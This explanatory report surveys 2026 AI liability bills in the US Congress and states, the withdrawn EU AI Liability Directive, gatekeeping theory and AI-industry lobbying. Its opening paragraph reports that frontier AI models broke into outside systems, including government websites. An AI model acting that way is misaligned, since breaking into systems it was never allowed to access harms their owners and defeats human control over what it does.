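In September 2026 the debate turned to AI agents, systems that carry out multistep tasks, such as operating a computer, without a person directing each step. This came after AI companies disclosed that their frontier models had broken into outside systems, including government websites. On 29 September Hawley announced a bill that would hold developers responsible for recklessly designing agents and users responsible for recklessly deploying them. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported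 that the bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill by 1 October.

Recklessness means, roughly, ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, and it is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. The bill's effect therefore depends on how it treats state law. If the new claim were added to existing state claims, injured companies and people would gain an option. If it replaced them, some could end up worse off, because a firm that had been careless but not reckless might escape liability. The RISE Act uses the same threshold, since its shield does not cover recklessness.

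At a Senate subcommittee hearing that Hawley chaired on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, testified that consumer protection law and state tort law could already support civil cases over AI agents. He still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Democrats on the panel concentrated on mandatory safety standards, while most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China. Blumenthal promoted a different bill he had written with Hawley, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems.

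The Trump administration has also endorsed liability, but under existing law. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks thought existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that it might be too weak, partly because there are few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm or on how careful developers have to be. A model's behaviour depends on both its developer and its user, so each has a reason to blame the other. Bills like the AI LEAD Act are meant to answer these questions, which the administration's position would leave to the courts.

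Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had pressed for more data on stopped robotaxis, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. According to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. A third party is anyone other than the developer and its customer, such as a business whose network an agent breaks into. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on frontier AI safety. She released the CLAIM Act draft less than three months before the end of this Congress, so its lack of progress shows little about its prospects.

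### Four state bills

Two of the state bills take opposite positions on whether a developer should pay when its model injures people who never used it. Rhode Island's S 358, from 2025, would have made developers strictly liable for some of these injuries, however careful they had been. The claimant would have had to show that the model did something that would be a tort if a person did it, and that the user neither intended nor could have foreseen it. The rationale for such proposals is that the developer gains from a risky technology, while bystanders have no contract with the developer and no way to reduce the risk. The bill did not get past a Senate committee.

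Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in 2026 with OpenAI's support, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", which included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore have avoided liability in the cases where damages would be largest. Supporters can argue that a single such claim might bankrupt a company, and that developers should get some protection in return for publishing safety reports. The bill has not become law.

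California's SB 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, took another approach to shielding developers. It was mainly about lawsuits, unlike SB 1047, the better-known AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025. Private organisations approved by the state attorney general would have certified AI developers that met their safety standards. In the form that drew most attention in spring 2025, the bill would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Its effect would have depended heavily on how strict the certifiers were, and they would have had an interest in attracting developers as clients.

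SB 813 stalled in the state Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025 and missed the January 2026 deadline for bills carried over from 2025.

New Jersey's A5607, sponsored by Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen, is still pending and would regulate chatbots as consumer products. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reported that providers would have a duty to ensure that using their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user", and that they could be liable even if they took all reasonable care. The bill would cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It would apply to businesses that distribute a chatbot as well as to its developer, whereas the AI LEAD Act would exempt most deployers.

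The New Jersey bill would also ban the sale of chat logs, generally limit their storage to two years, and stop providers from presenting a chatbot's answers as professional advice. Each violation of the bill's specific requirements could bring a civil penalty of $5,000, and affected users could sue for their actual losses and legal costs. A legislator might oppose the bill over any of these provisions, so a vote on it is not purely a vote on strict liability.

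The sponsors introduced A5607 on 5 October 2026. On 19 October the Assembly Public Safety and Preparedness Committee approved it by five votes to one, with one abstention. It then went to the Appropriations Committee, where it remained on 17 November, according to Giella. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* traces the bill to a model bill that the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. A similarly named bill in the US House, the People-First Chatbot Act, would also let individuals sue, but Steptoe's summary does not mention strict liability.

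New Jersey legislators also have a milder bill, A5090, introduced in May 2026. It would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation on AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would excuse companies that made reasonable efforts.

### The European Union's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. A directive sets rules that each member state must write into its own law. This one covered claims based on fault, such as carelessness, and did not create strict liability. It was meant to help people who could not prove their case because they had no way to find out how an AI system worked.

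It would have done this in two ways. First, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the claimant had shown that her claim was plausible. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless the company proved otherwise. Second, a court could have presumed that a company's fault caused what the AI system did. The claimant would still have had to show that the company broke a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, that the breach probably influenced the system's output, and that the output caused her harm. The company could have rebutted this presumption too.

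On 11 February 2025 the Commission published its work programme for the year, which listed the directive among the proposals it meant to withdraw. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would consider whether to propose something else. The proposal needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and neither had settled its position after more than two years.

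Members of the Parliament disagreed about whether they wanted the directive. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who was steering it through the Legal Affairs Committee, opposed the withdrawal and argued that Europe needed common rules on AI liability. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was preparing the Internal Market Committee's opinion, had already recommended rejecting the proposal as premature. The EU had just adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software, which gave opponents a reason to wait to see how it worked.

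The Commission completed the withdrawal later in 2025. Members of the European Parliament cannot easily get around such a decision because, with few exceptions, only the Commission can propose laws. A US senator, by contrast, can reintroduce a lapsed bill the following week.

The Commission's explanation fits the view that too few legislators wanted the directive, but it is the Commission's forecast, and the full Parliament never voted on the directive. The explanation also leaves unclear whether the governments objected to easier lawsuits in general or to adding this proposal to the new product liability rules.

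### How far the bills belong together

Ordinary tort law already applies to AI, but nobody can be sure how courts will use it, and the sponsor of each of these proposals wants to settle part of that question in advance. Several proposals also address the fact that developers usually hold the evidence about why a model behaved as it did. The EU directive would have forced disclosure, the AI LEAD Act would let courts infer a defect, and S 358 would have removed the need to prove that the developer was careless. SB 813 and SB 3444 would have offered developers protection if they submitted to outside checks or published information.

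The bills also differ in ways that make a single count misleading. AI developers stood to gain from the RISE Act, SB 813 and SB 3444 and to lose from most of the others. If all of them fail, industry lobbying alone cannot explain it, because companies will also have failed to pass the bills that would have shielded them. Even policies on harm by AI agents vary enough that *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts them into three groups by their relationship to liability.

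The bills also protect different people. New Jersey's duty is to a chatbot's users, while Rhode Island's bill covered only people who had not used the model. The RISE Act concerns the patients and clients of professionals. A legislator could consistently support strict liability for harm to bystanders, who never agreed to any risk, and oppose it for harm to users, who chose the product.

The DEFIANCE Act has gone further than the other bills and differs most from them. It would let people sue individuals who knowingly make or share sexually explicit deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it in July 2024 and again in January 2026, both times by unanimous consent, meaning no senator objected. An attempt to pass the Section 230 bill the same way failed in 2023. But the DEFIANCE Act's defendants would mainly be people who misuse AI tools, so the votes are better evidence of senators' views on deepfakes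 than of whether they would make AI developers liable.

Democrats lead many of the less prominent bills. Steptoe's tracker lists at least seven other Democratic bills that would give individuals a right to sue, on subjects from discrimination by algorithms to personalised grocery prices. Several combine that right with enforcement by state officials and the Federal Trade Commission, so a Republican might object to the regulation rather than the lawsuits. Republicans have also proposed rights to sue. Harriet Hageman of Wyoming sponsored one for citizens injured when federal employees press AI providers to limit what their systems produce, and Beth Van Duyne of Texas and two Democrats sponsored one for visual artists whose style others imitate without permission. None of these bills had moved past introduction by August 2026, and neither had the AI LEAD Act, which has support from both parties.

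## The view that committee chairs and party leaders keep the bills from a vote

The AI LEAD Act had support from both parties but stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee. One explanation is that the committee's chair or the party's leaders prefer current law. Political scientists call the power to keep a bill from a vote of the whole chamber gatekeeping. If gatekeeping explains why liability bills stall, a few legislators are blocking bills that a majority may already want.

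In 1885 Woodrow Wilson, then a scholar of Congress, complained that bills sent to committee went to "dim dungeons of silence". Later theorists tried to work out which bills a chair would block and why the other members tolerated this.

### When a chair prefers present law

In a simple example, liability for AI harms runs on a scale from 0 (full immunity for developers) to 10 (strict liability for everything), and present law is at 4. The median legislator, the member in the middle of the chamber whose vote decides a simple majority, wants 6. The committee chair wants 3. Each prefers whichever outcome is closer to their own ideal.

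If the chair reports a bill, members can amend it on the floor, and they will amend it to 6. Any other proposal loses to 6, because the median legislator and everyone on one side of her make up a majority. The chair is therefore choosing between 4 and 6, whatever the committee's text contains. Present law is 1 away from the chair's ideal and the amended bill would be 3 away, so the chair keeps the bill in committee and the law stays at 4, although a majority would have changed it.

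A chair whose ideal is 7 would report the same bill. In general, a chair blocks a bill when present law is closer to the chair's ideal than the median legislator's ideal is. With present law at 4 and the median at 6, a chair whose ideal is below 5 blocks the bill.

| Chair's ideal | Distance to present law (4) | Distance to amended bill (6) | What the chair does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Blocks |
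| 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Blocks |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Reports |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | Reports |

The chair at 4.5 wants slightly more liability than the law now imposes but still blocks the bill, because the full chamber would raise liability too far. So a chair can sincerely praise a bill's aims and still refuse to hold a markup.

The rule also covers liability shields. If the median legislator wanted 2, a chair at 6 would block a shield that a majority would have passed. But on a single scale, a majority wants to move the law in one direction at most, and a bill that goes the other way would lose even if the chair reported it. So gatekeeping does not easily explain why the AI LEAD Act, which widens liability, and the RISE Act, which narrows it, have both stalled in the same Senate. It could explain both only if senators treat AI tools for professionals as a separate issue from AI products in general,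 with a different median. They might, since a patient can still sue a doctor who relied on a faulty tool.

The example also leaves out the Senate filibuster and the president's veto, which can stop a bill that every chair supports.

### A second chance to kill the bill

Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed the chair's problem in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983). If a committee can only decide whether a bill reaches the floor, members may then amend the bill into something the committee likes less than present law. To avoid that risk, the committee may block bills that could have left everyone better off. Suppose liability is measured on a scale where higher numbers mean more liability, and present law is at 4, the chair wants 6 and the median legislator wants 9. The floor would move the bill to 9, which is further from the chair's preference than present law is, so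 the chair blocks it, even though both would have preferred a law at 7 to present law.

Shepsle and Weingast argued in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) that committees escape this trap because they get to act on the bill again at the end. Most of the negotiators who write a conference report come from the committees that handled the bill, and if they refuse to agree, the bill dies. In the example, the chair would kill anything above 8, since 8 is as far from 6 as present law is. Members who want 9 know this, so they vote down amendments that go past 8, and the chair can safely report the bill.

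On this account, members who seem to defer to a committee's expertise are really responding to a threat. This would also explain why bills that members force out of committee seldom become law, since the committee they bypassed gets another chance to stop them. To check that committees did control conferences, Shepsle and Weingast counted the members each chamber sent to them from 1981 to 1983. They left out two exceptionally large budget bills and sorted the other conferences into three types. Neither chamber sent more than three members from outside the responsible committees to all the conferences of one type combined in any year, even when it sent more than a hundred members in total.

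That evidence is dated, because Congress now sends few bills to conference committees and party leaders negotiate many final texts themselves. Much of this last veto has therefore moved from chairs to leaders.

Christophe Crombez, Tim Groseclose and Keith Krehbiel asked in *Gatekeeping* (2006) why a legislature would give anyone the power to keep a bill from a vote. They compared this power with an ordinary veto over the finished proposal, held by the same person, and found that the veto was better for the members as a group. For example, say the current law is at 4 on a policy scale, the chair prefers 6 and the median member prefers 9. If the chair blocks the bill, the law stays at 4. With a veto instead, the law can move to about 8, which the median member much prefers and the chair likes no less than 4. If members have so little reason to grant gatekeeping rights, chairs may owe their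 power less to the rules than to their colleagues' reluctance to overrule them.

### Party leaders as gatekeepers

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins centred the theory on the majority party rather than the committee. They argued that members of the majority party share a reputation with voters and give their leaders the job of protecting it. Leaders and chairs therefore block bills that would pass on the floor but that most of the party opposes. House Republicans have an informal version of this, the Hastert Rule, under which a Republican Speaker brings up a bill only if most Republicans support it.

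On the liability scale, the majority party's middle member now takes the place of the chair. If that member is at 3 and the chamber's median is at 6, the party would rather keep any law between 0 and 6 than let the floor vote. If an election brings in a majority party whose middle member is at 8, its leaders protect laws between 6 and 10 instead. A law at 4 then becomes open to change, even if the chamber's median has not moved.

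Cox and McCubbins relied heavily on what they called rolls, votes in which a bill passes although most of a party's members oppose it. In the US House, this has happened to the majority party on only a few per cent of final votes, and to the minority party on far more.

Jackman (2013), in *Letting Majorities Rule*, described a prominent case of a party leader keeping a bill from a vote. The Senate passed an immigration bill with support from both parties on 27 June 2013. John Boehner, the Republican Speaker, invoked the Hastert Rule, and the House never voted on the bill. Some House Republicans favoured its path to citizenship, but without a vote, nobody can be sure that enough of them would have joined the Democrats to pass it.

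Krehbiel made two objections to the party theory. First, a majority can always discharge a bill from committee, so a bill that stays there may lack a majority. Second, he argued in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007) that low roll rates prove little. Suppose again that the majority party is at 3 and the median is at 6. If the law is at 9 and the floor moves it to 6, most of the majority party is pleased. Only changes to laws between 0 and 6 produce a majority roll. If members rarely propose such changes, the majority party will rarely lose, even in a legislature where its leaders have no power over the agenda. The median legislator also usually belongs to the majority party, which makes large disagreements between the two less common.

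### The cost of overruling a chair

Defenders of the theory reply that members can force a bill out of committee, a step called discharge, but that doing so can hurt them. Jackman explained why members in the middle of the House, who would gain most from discharge, hold back. Each committee's control over its subject depends on other committees respecting it, so a member who helps take a bill from another committee invites others to take bills from hers. Majority-party members also depend on their leaders for committee seats and campaign money. Since the 1990s the House has published the names of those who sign discharge petitions, which lets leaders see who is defying them.

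Figures on discharge petitions up to 2013 support this. House members had filed 544 petitions since 1935, and 36 had reached the required 218 signatures. The House passed 17 of the bills those 36 petitions covered, and three became law: a minimum-wage law in 1938, a federal pay rise in 1960 and a campaign finance law in 2002. None of the 74 petitions filed after 2002 had gathered enough signatures when Jackman wrote.

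Petitions have done better since, reaching 218 signatures for the Social Security Fairness Act in 2024 and the Epstein Files Transparency Act in 2025, and both bills became law. But the House passed them by 327 to 75 and 427 to 1, so members were breaking with their leaders over bills that few members wanted to be seen opposing. Few voters are likely to press their representatives as hard over the design-defect test in a product liability bill.

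A discharge petition can also work without reaching the required 218 signatures. In 1963 Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, started one to free the civil rights bill from the Rules Committee. Before Christmas he was 50 signatures short. Members then went home, found strong support for the bill among voters, and signed in larger numbers when they returned. The Rules Committee released the bill before he reached 218. Counts of successful petitions therefore understate how far the procedure limits chairs. The absence of a petition also doesn't show whether a majority supports the bill a chair is holding.

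### Tests in state legislatures

The ambiguity is hard to resolve inside Congress, where every bill in a chamber faces the same rules. Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman used differences in rules between states in *Legislative Organization and the Second Face of Power* (2013). They recorded whether committees in chambers across the country could decline to hear or report a bill, and how much control the majority party had over the floor calendar, then compared how often majority parties were rolled. Majority parties were rolled less often where the rules let their members block bills. Krehbiel's argument can explain why rolls are rare, but it does not obviously explain why they are rarer where committees have more power to block bills.

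Jackman also used votes from 1999 and 2000 to test whether discharge rules weaken committees' power to block bills. About four-fifths of the 99 state chambers let committees block bills, and nine in ten of those also have a discharge procedure. Among chambers whose committees could block bills, majority roll rates were about two percentage points higher where members could discharge bills. In a chamber that takes 1,600 votes, that is about 32 more bills passed against the wishes of most of the majority party. Roll rates were nearly 7 per cent in chambers where members could move to discharge a bill at once, and 4.6 per cent where they had to wait.

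The direction of these results fits gatekeeping, but the comparison of discharge procedures relies on only about eight chambers that had blocking committees and no such procedure. States with strong committees may also differ from other states in how polarised their parties are or how professional their legislators are.

Another weakness of roll rates is that they count only bills that reached a vote, while the theory is about bills that did not. *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping* (Thieme 2021) covers both kinds. Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin record whether organisations support or oppose the bills they lobby on, including bills that never reach the floor. Thieme used those positions to estimate where existing law stood on an ideological scale for both kinds of bill, which shows whether legislators were protecting the laws that the theory expects them to protect.

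Thieme found substantial gatekeeping, but the evidence pointed specifically to the majority party only in the Iowa House and the Wisconsin Assembly. In the other chambers, Thieme could not separate partisan gatekeeping from gatekeeping that does not follow party lines, and strong party institutions did not always produce mostly partisan gatekeeping. This is the best evidence that legislatures keep bills from a vote for the reasons the theory gives. It is less clear how well the finding applies to AI liability, because the study used a general ideological scale. Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin are far apart on that scale, yet they wrote the AI LEAD Act together.

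### Eleven AI bills waiting for the House floor

A hostile chair cannot be the reason for every failure. John Thune sponsored the AV START Act and chaired the committee that approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it. After committee, party leaders control the floor schedule, and a backlog of AI bills was building there in 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

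The House Science Committee had approved ten AI bills at one markup on 25 June (House Science Committee Democrats, *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*), and these probably make up most of the eleven. One, approved unanimously, would write into law the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and authorise $20 million a year for it. Another, approved 29 to 0, would make permanent a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), others would set up voluntary programmes for tracking flaws in AI systems and documenting models, or pay for training and education. None of the ten would change who pays for harm.

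Two exchanges at the markup match the theory closely. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend a bill on measuring data centres' energy and water use to also cover their effects on nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if she offered the amendment, and she did not offer it. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, answered that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume an amendment would be considered. The chair's side preferred no bill to one that members might amend. The chair at 3 on the liability scale faces the same choice. Babin also put off a dispute over the standards centre's budget, saying the committee should not endanger the bill's later progress. Shepsle and Weingast saw this kind of caution as a sign that a committee's power has limits.

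The delay that followed is harder to fit into the Cox and McCubbins account. Republicans on the committee had voted for the bills, so party leaders had little reason to fear a roll, and the House can pass uncontested bills quickly under suspension of the rules. Leaders had also not shut out AI bills altogether. The House passed the committee's Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act on 23 February (House Science Committee Democrats, *Chairman Babin, Ranking Member Lofgren Applaud House Passage*, 2026). Leaders more likely gave the bills low priority than opposed them. A similar delay had happened before. The committee approved nine AI bills in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), including the CREATE AI Act, the computing bill that it approved again in 2026.

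There is better evidence of deliberate blocking for bills that would regulate AI companies. In September 2026 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill for federal testing of AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, and had said Congress should "not smother American innovation". The House took up a bill that week on who pays for data centres' power. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

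Some senators cited a lack of time. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an Associated Press survey of members in which the Florida Republican Rick Scott listed unfinished work, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" A shortage of time does not rule out gatekeeping, because leaders who cannot schedule everything will probably drop the bills they dislike first. But Johnson's refusal shows only that he did not want a vote, not that the bills had 218 supporters in the House.

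State legislative leaders can do the same to a governor of their own party. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis promoted bills to restrict AI systems' use of people's names and images without consent. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in March that the bills had struggled in the state House, whose Republican Speaker, Danny Perez, preferred to let federal regulators lead.

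### Bills that belong to several committees

An AI liability bill rarely falls within one committee's jurisdiction. In the House it may go to both Energy and Commerce and Judiciary, and each committee that can hold it up adds another chair whose preferences matter. Suppose present law is at 4, the median is at 6, and a bill to move the law to 6 needs the approval of three chairs, who want 7, 6 and 4.5. The first two would report it, but the third would not, because 4.5 is closer to 4 than to 6, so the law stays at 4. If three chairs each had a 70 per cent chance of favouring a bill, independently of one another, the chance that all three did would be about 34 per cent.

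When House leaders want a bill, referral to several committees is less of an obstacle than the number of committees suggests. The Speaker can set a deadline for the additional committees, and the Rules Committee can bring to the floor a bill that no committee has reported. Extra committees mostly give indifferent or opposed leaders a reason to wait. In the Senate, a chair who thinks a bill went to the wrong committee can refuse unanimous consent, as any senator can.

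A broad federal framework for AI touches more committees than a liability bill does. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan drafted one that would combine the standards centre and the computing programme with frontier safety rules, preemption of many state AI laws and monitoring of AI's effects on jobs. The Science Committee passed separate bills on the standards centre and the computing programme in a single day. The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) reported in August that no federal framework had got out of committee, although the White House had published a blueprint in March. This contrast doesn't prove that committee jurisdiction is the obstacle, because preemption also divides members in a way that research computing does not.

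In November, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) blamed jurisdiction rather than policy for the lack of a law. The New York Times report it summarised was more cautious, and named the slow pace of legislating as well as fights between the committees that claim jurisdiction. Faisal also pointed to proposals to bypass those committees, such as a resolution to create a Senate select committee on AI.

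If Faisal is right, the liability scale leaves out part of what chairs want. A chair at 7 should report a bill that the floor will amend to 6, but might hold it back if they expect a rival committee to take over the subject. Replacing a chair at 3 with one at 7 would free a bill that the old chair had blocked over policy. It would do less for a bill held up by a dispute over jurisdiction, because the new chair would lead the same committee and face the same rivals.

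## The view that organised interests stop the bills

A chair who holds back a liability bill may be doing what groups outside Congress want. People who blame such groups tend to think either that AI and vehicle companies defeat the bills, or that the companies and their usual opponents (trial lawyers, unions and consumer groups) can each block the other's bills but can't pass their own.

Companies have also failed to get liability shields such as the RISE Act and SB 813 passed, which counts against the idea that they control the outcome. These failures are only weak evidence of a deadlock, because most bills of any kind fail.

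### What lobbyists give to legislators

Research gives little support to the simplest theory, that interest groups buy votes with campaign donations. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) reviews the evidence, including a careful study which found that farm groups had influenced votes on the 1985 farm bill with extra contributions of only about $180. Hall and Deardorff doubted that legislators would sell their votes for so little. They also pointed out that groups give most to members who already agree with them, which makes little sense as a way of buying votes.

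Hall and Wayman (1990) suggested in *Buying Time* that donors are paying for effort. A member who agrees with a group will probably vote its way without a donation, but might not bother to draft amendments, attend the markup or persuade colleagues. They tested this on three House committees by comparing members' involvement in a bill with the money they had received. Among members who already sympathised with the donor, those who received more money were more involved. Among likely opponents, donations had no clear effect or were associated with less involvement. The study covers only three committees, and donors may choose members who would have been active anyway.

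Hall and Deardorff thought this theory still failed to explain how a donor could make a member keep the bargain. They proposed that lobbying is a subsidy, in which lobbyists give sympathetic legislators research, draft text and information about how colleagues will vote. Suppose a senator's staff have 40 hours a month for legislation and spend 10 of them on AI liability. Trial lawyers then offer help that doubles what the staff get done in each of those hours. The senator's views haven't changed, but staff time now goes further on this issue, so she might raise it to 14 hours. Her office would then get 28 hours' worth of work done on AI liability instead of 10, and have 26 hours left for everything else instead of 30.

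This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, and why public interest groups with no money to donate still get meetings. But Hall and Deardorff presented no new data and left their hypotheses for others to test.

Lobbying probably explains only part of why liability bills stall. A bill's supporters need help at every stage, but a chair who dislikes the bill can ignore it without a lobbyist's help. Companies' help should matter more when blocking takes work, such as writing a rival bill or winning over colleagues before a markup.

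### The advantage of defending present law

The largest study of lobbying outcomes is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They randomly sampled 98 issues on which people lobbied the federal government between 1999 and 2002. According to UNC Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine, they interviewed more than 300 people, studied 20,000 lobbying reports and followed each issue for four years to see who won.

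Sixty per cent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. The team attributed much of the pattern to the advantage of defending existing law. Opponents can stop a new law by winning at any one stage.

Money could still matter despite the 5 per cent figure. If both sides spend heavily, the richer side will not win much more often, but a side that stopped spending might lose badly. According to a review from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, both sides of an issue often had large resources. The review also described four years as a short time, since policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two. Bills on self-driving vehicles have now been before Congress for nine years. The study behind the figure also predates super PACs,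 which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Existing law often reflects earlier lobbying, so a group that opposes a bill may be defending rules it won years ago. That is less true of AI liability, because judges developed most of tort law before AI companies existed. The defender's advantage helps companies when they oppose the AI LEAD Act, which would make them easier to sue, and trial lawyers when they oppose a bill that would shield companies from liability.

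### How groups get bills past a chair

Lorenz (2017) argued in *Prioritized Interests* that when committee chairs choose which bills to consider, they prefer ones that could survive the later stages. They therefore look for bills whose supporters come from many industries and causes and can reach many legislators. He measured this breadth of support as the variety of groups supporting a bill minus the variety opposing it.

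LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* summarises a study of more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Bills with more varied support were more likely to get a markup. Other things being equal, large coalitions did worse than small ones. Campaign contributions from the groups on each side made no detectable difference. The effect of variety was stronger when the two parties shared control of Congress and the White House, as they will from January.

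The data cover only groups' public positions, and groups may prefer to endorse bills that already look likely to move. But if Lorenz is right, the AI LEAD Act should have had a reasonable chance of a markup, since its supporters were varied and included child-safety groups, trial lawyers and an AI company. One bill is weak evidence about an average effect, though, and its opponents may have been even more varied.

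Kistner and Shor (2025), in *Opening the Gates*, model how interest groups affect gatekeeping by the majority party. A party gatekeeper adds the party's support for a bill to the net support of interest groups, and lets the bill through if the total is above zero. Suppose most of the party mildly favours a liability bill, which counts as +2, but organised groups oppose it, which counts as −3. The total is −1, so the gatekeeper blocks the bill. Companies could defeat a bill this way even if most of the chamber would vote for it.

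If trial lawyers then add +3, the two groups cancel out and the party's own preference decides. Two equally strong lobbies therefore produce a deadlock only if at least two people or voting blocs who can each block the bill listen to different lobbies. In Congress, these might be a Republican chair who agrees with business and 41 Democratic senators who agree with trial lawyers.

Kistner and Shor tested the model on bills from Colorado, Montana and Nebraska between 2011 and 2020, using reports in which lobbyists had to state their position on each bill. Among 2,898 bills that most of the majority party opposed, each one-unit rise in net group support, measured on a logarithmic scale, was associated with a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of passing. On that scale, a bill with ten supporting groups and no opponents would have a chance about 24 points higher than a bill with no groups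 on either side. A bill with ten groups on each side would have no such advantage.

Kistner and Shor used Nebraska as a check because its legislature is officially nonpartisan and lacks this kind of party gatekeeping. The effect there was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, as the model predicts. But the sample had only 197 bills, and the margin of error was wide enough to include the effect found in the other two states. They also measured party support from final passage votes, so the measure can't directly cover bills that died without one. Their results are better evidence that groups help unpopular bills through than that groups stop popular ones.

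### What AI companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

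The older technology companies still spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million over the same period, and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million. These half-year figures come from Financial Times reporting summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts the first-quarter total for 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

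These totals don't show how much a company spent against a particular liability bill, because federal lobbying reports list the issues and bills that a client's lobbyists worked on but don't divide the money among them. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in this Congress, and the companies also lobby on data centres, government contracts and controls on advanced models. The timing also weakens the argument that this money stalled the bills. The AV START Act failed in 2018, long before AI developers spent on this scale, and the AI LEAD Act had stalled in committee before spending increased in 2026.

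The companies also disagree with each other about regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But POGO noted that some companies favour more oversight, and one of them helped pay for a large campaign for it.

Industry supported the SELF DRIVE Act. In a letter backing the January draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce counted 34 states with their own automated-vehicle laws and estimated that self-driving cars could prevent 12,000 deaths a year. Consumer groups and unions opposed the bill, so if lobbying did stall it, the companies were on the losing side.

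### The 2026 midterm elections

The companies and their investors also spent heavily on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the midterms to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

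Most of this money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million, which was more than two-fifths of what the two networks spent in all the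 primaries.

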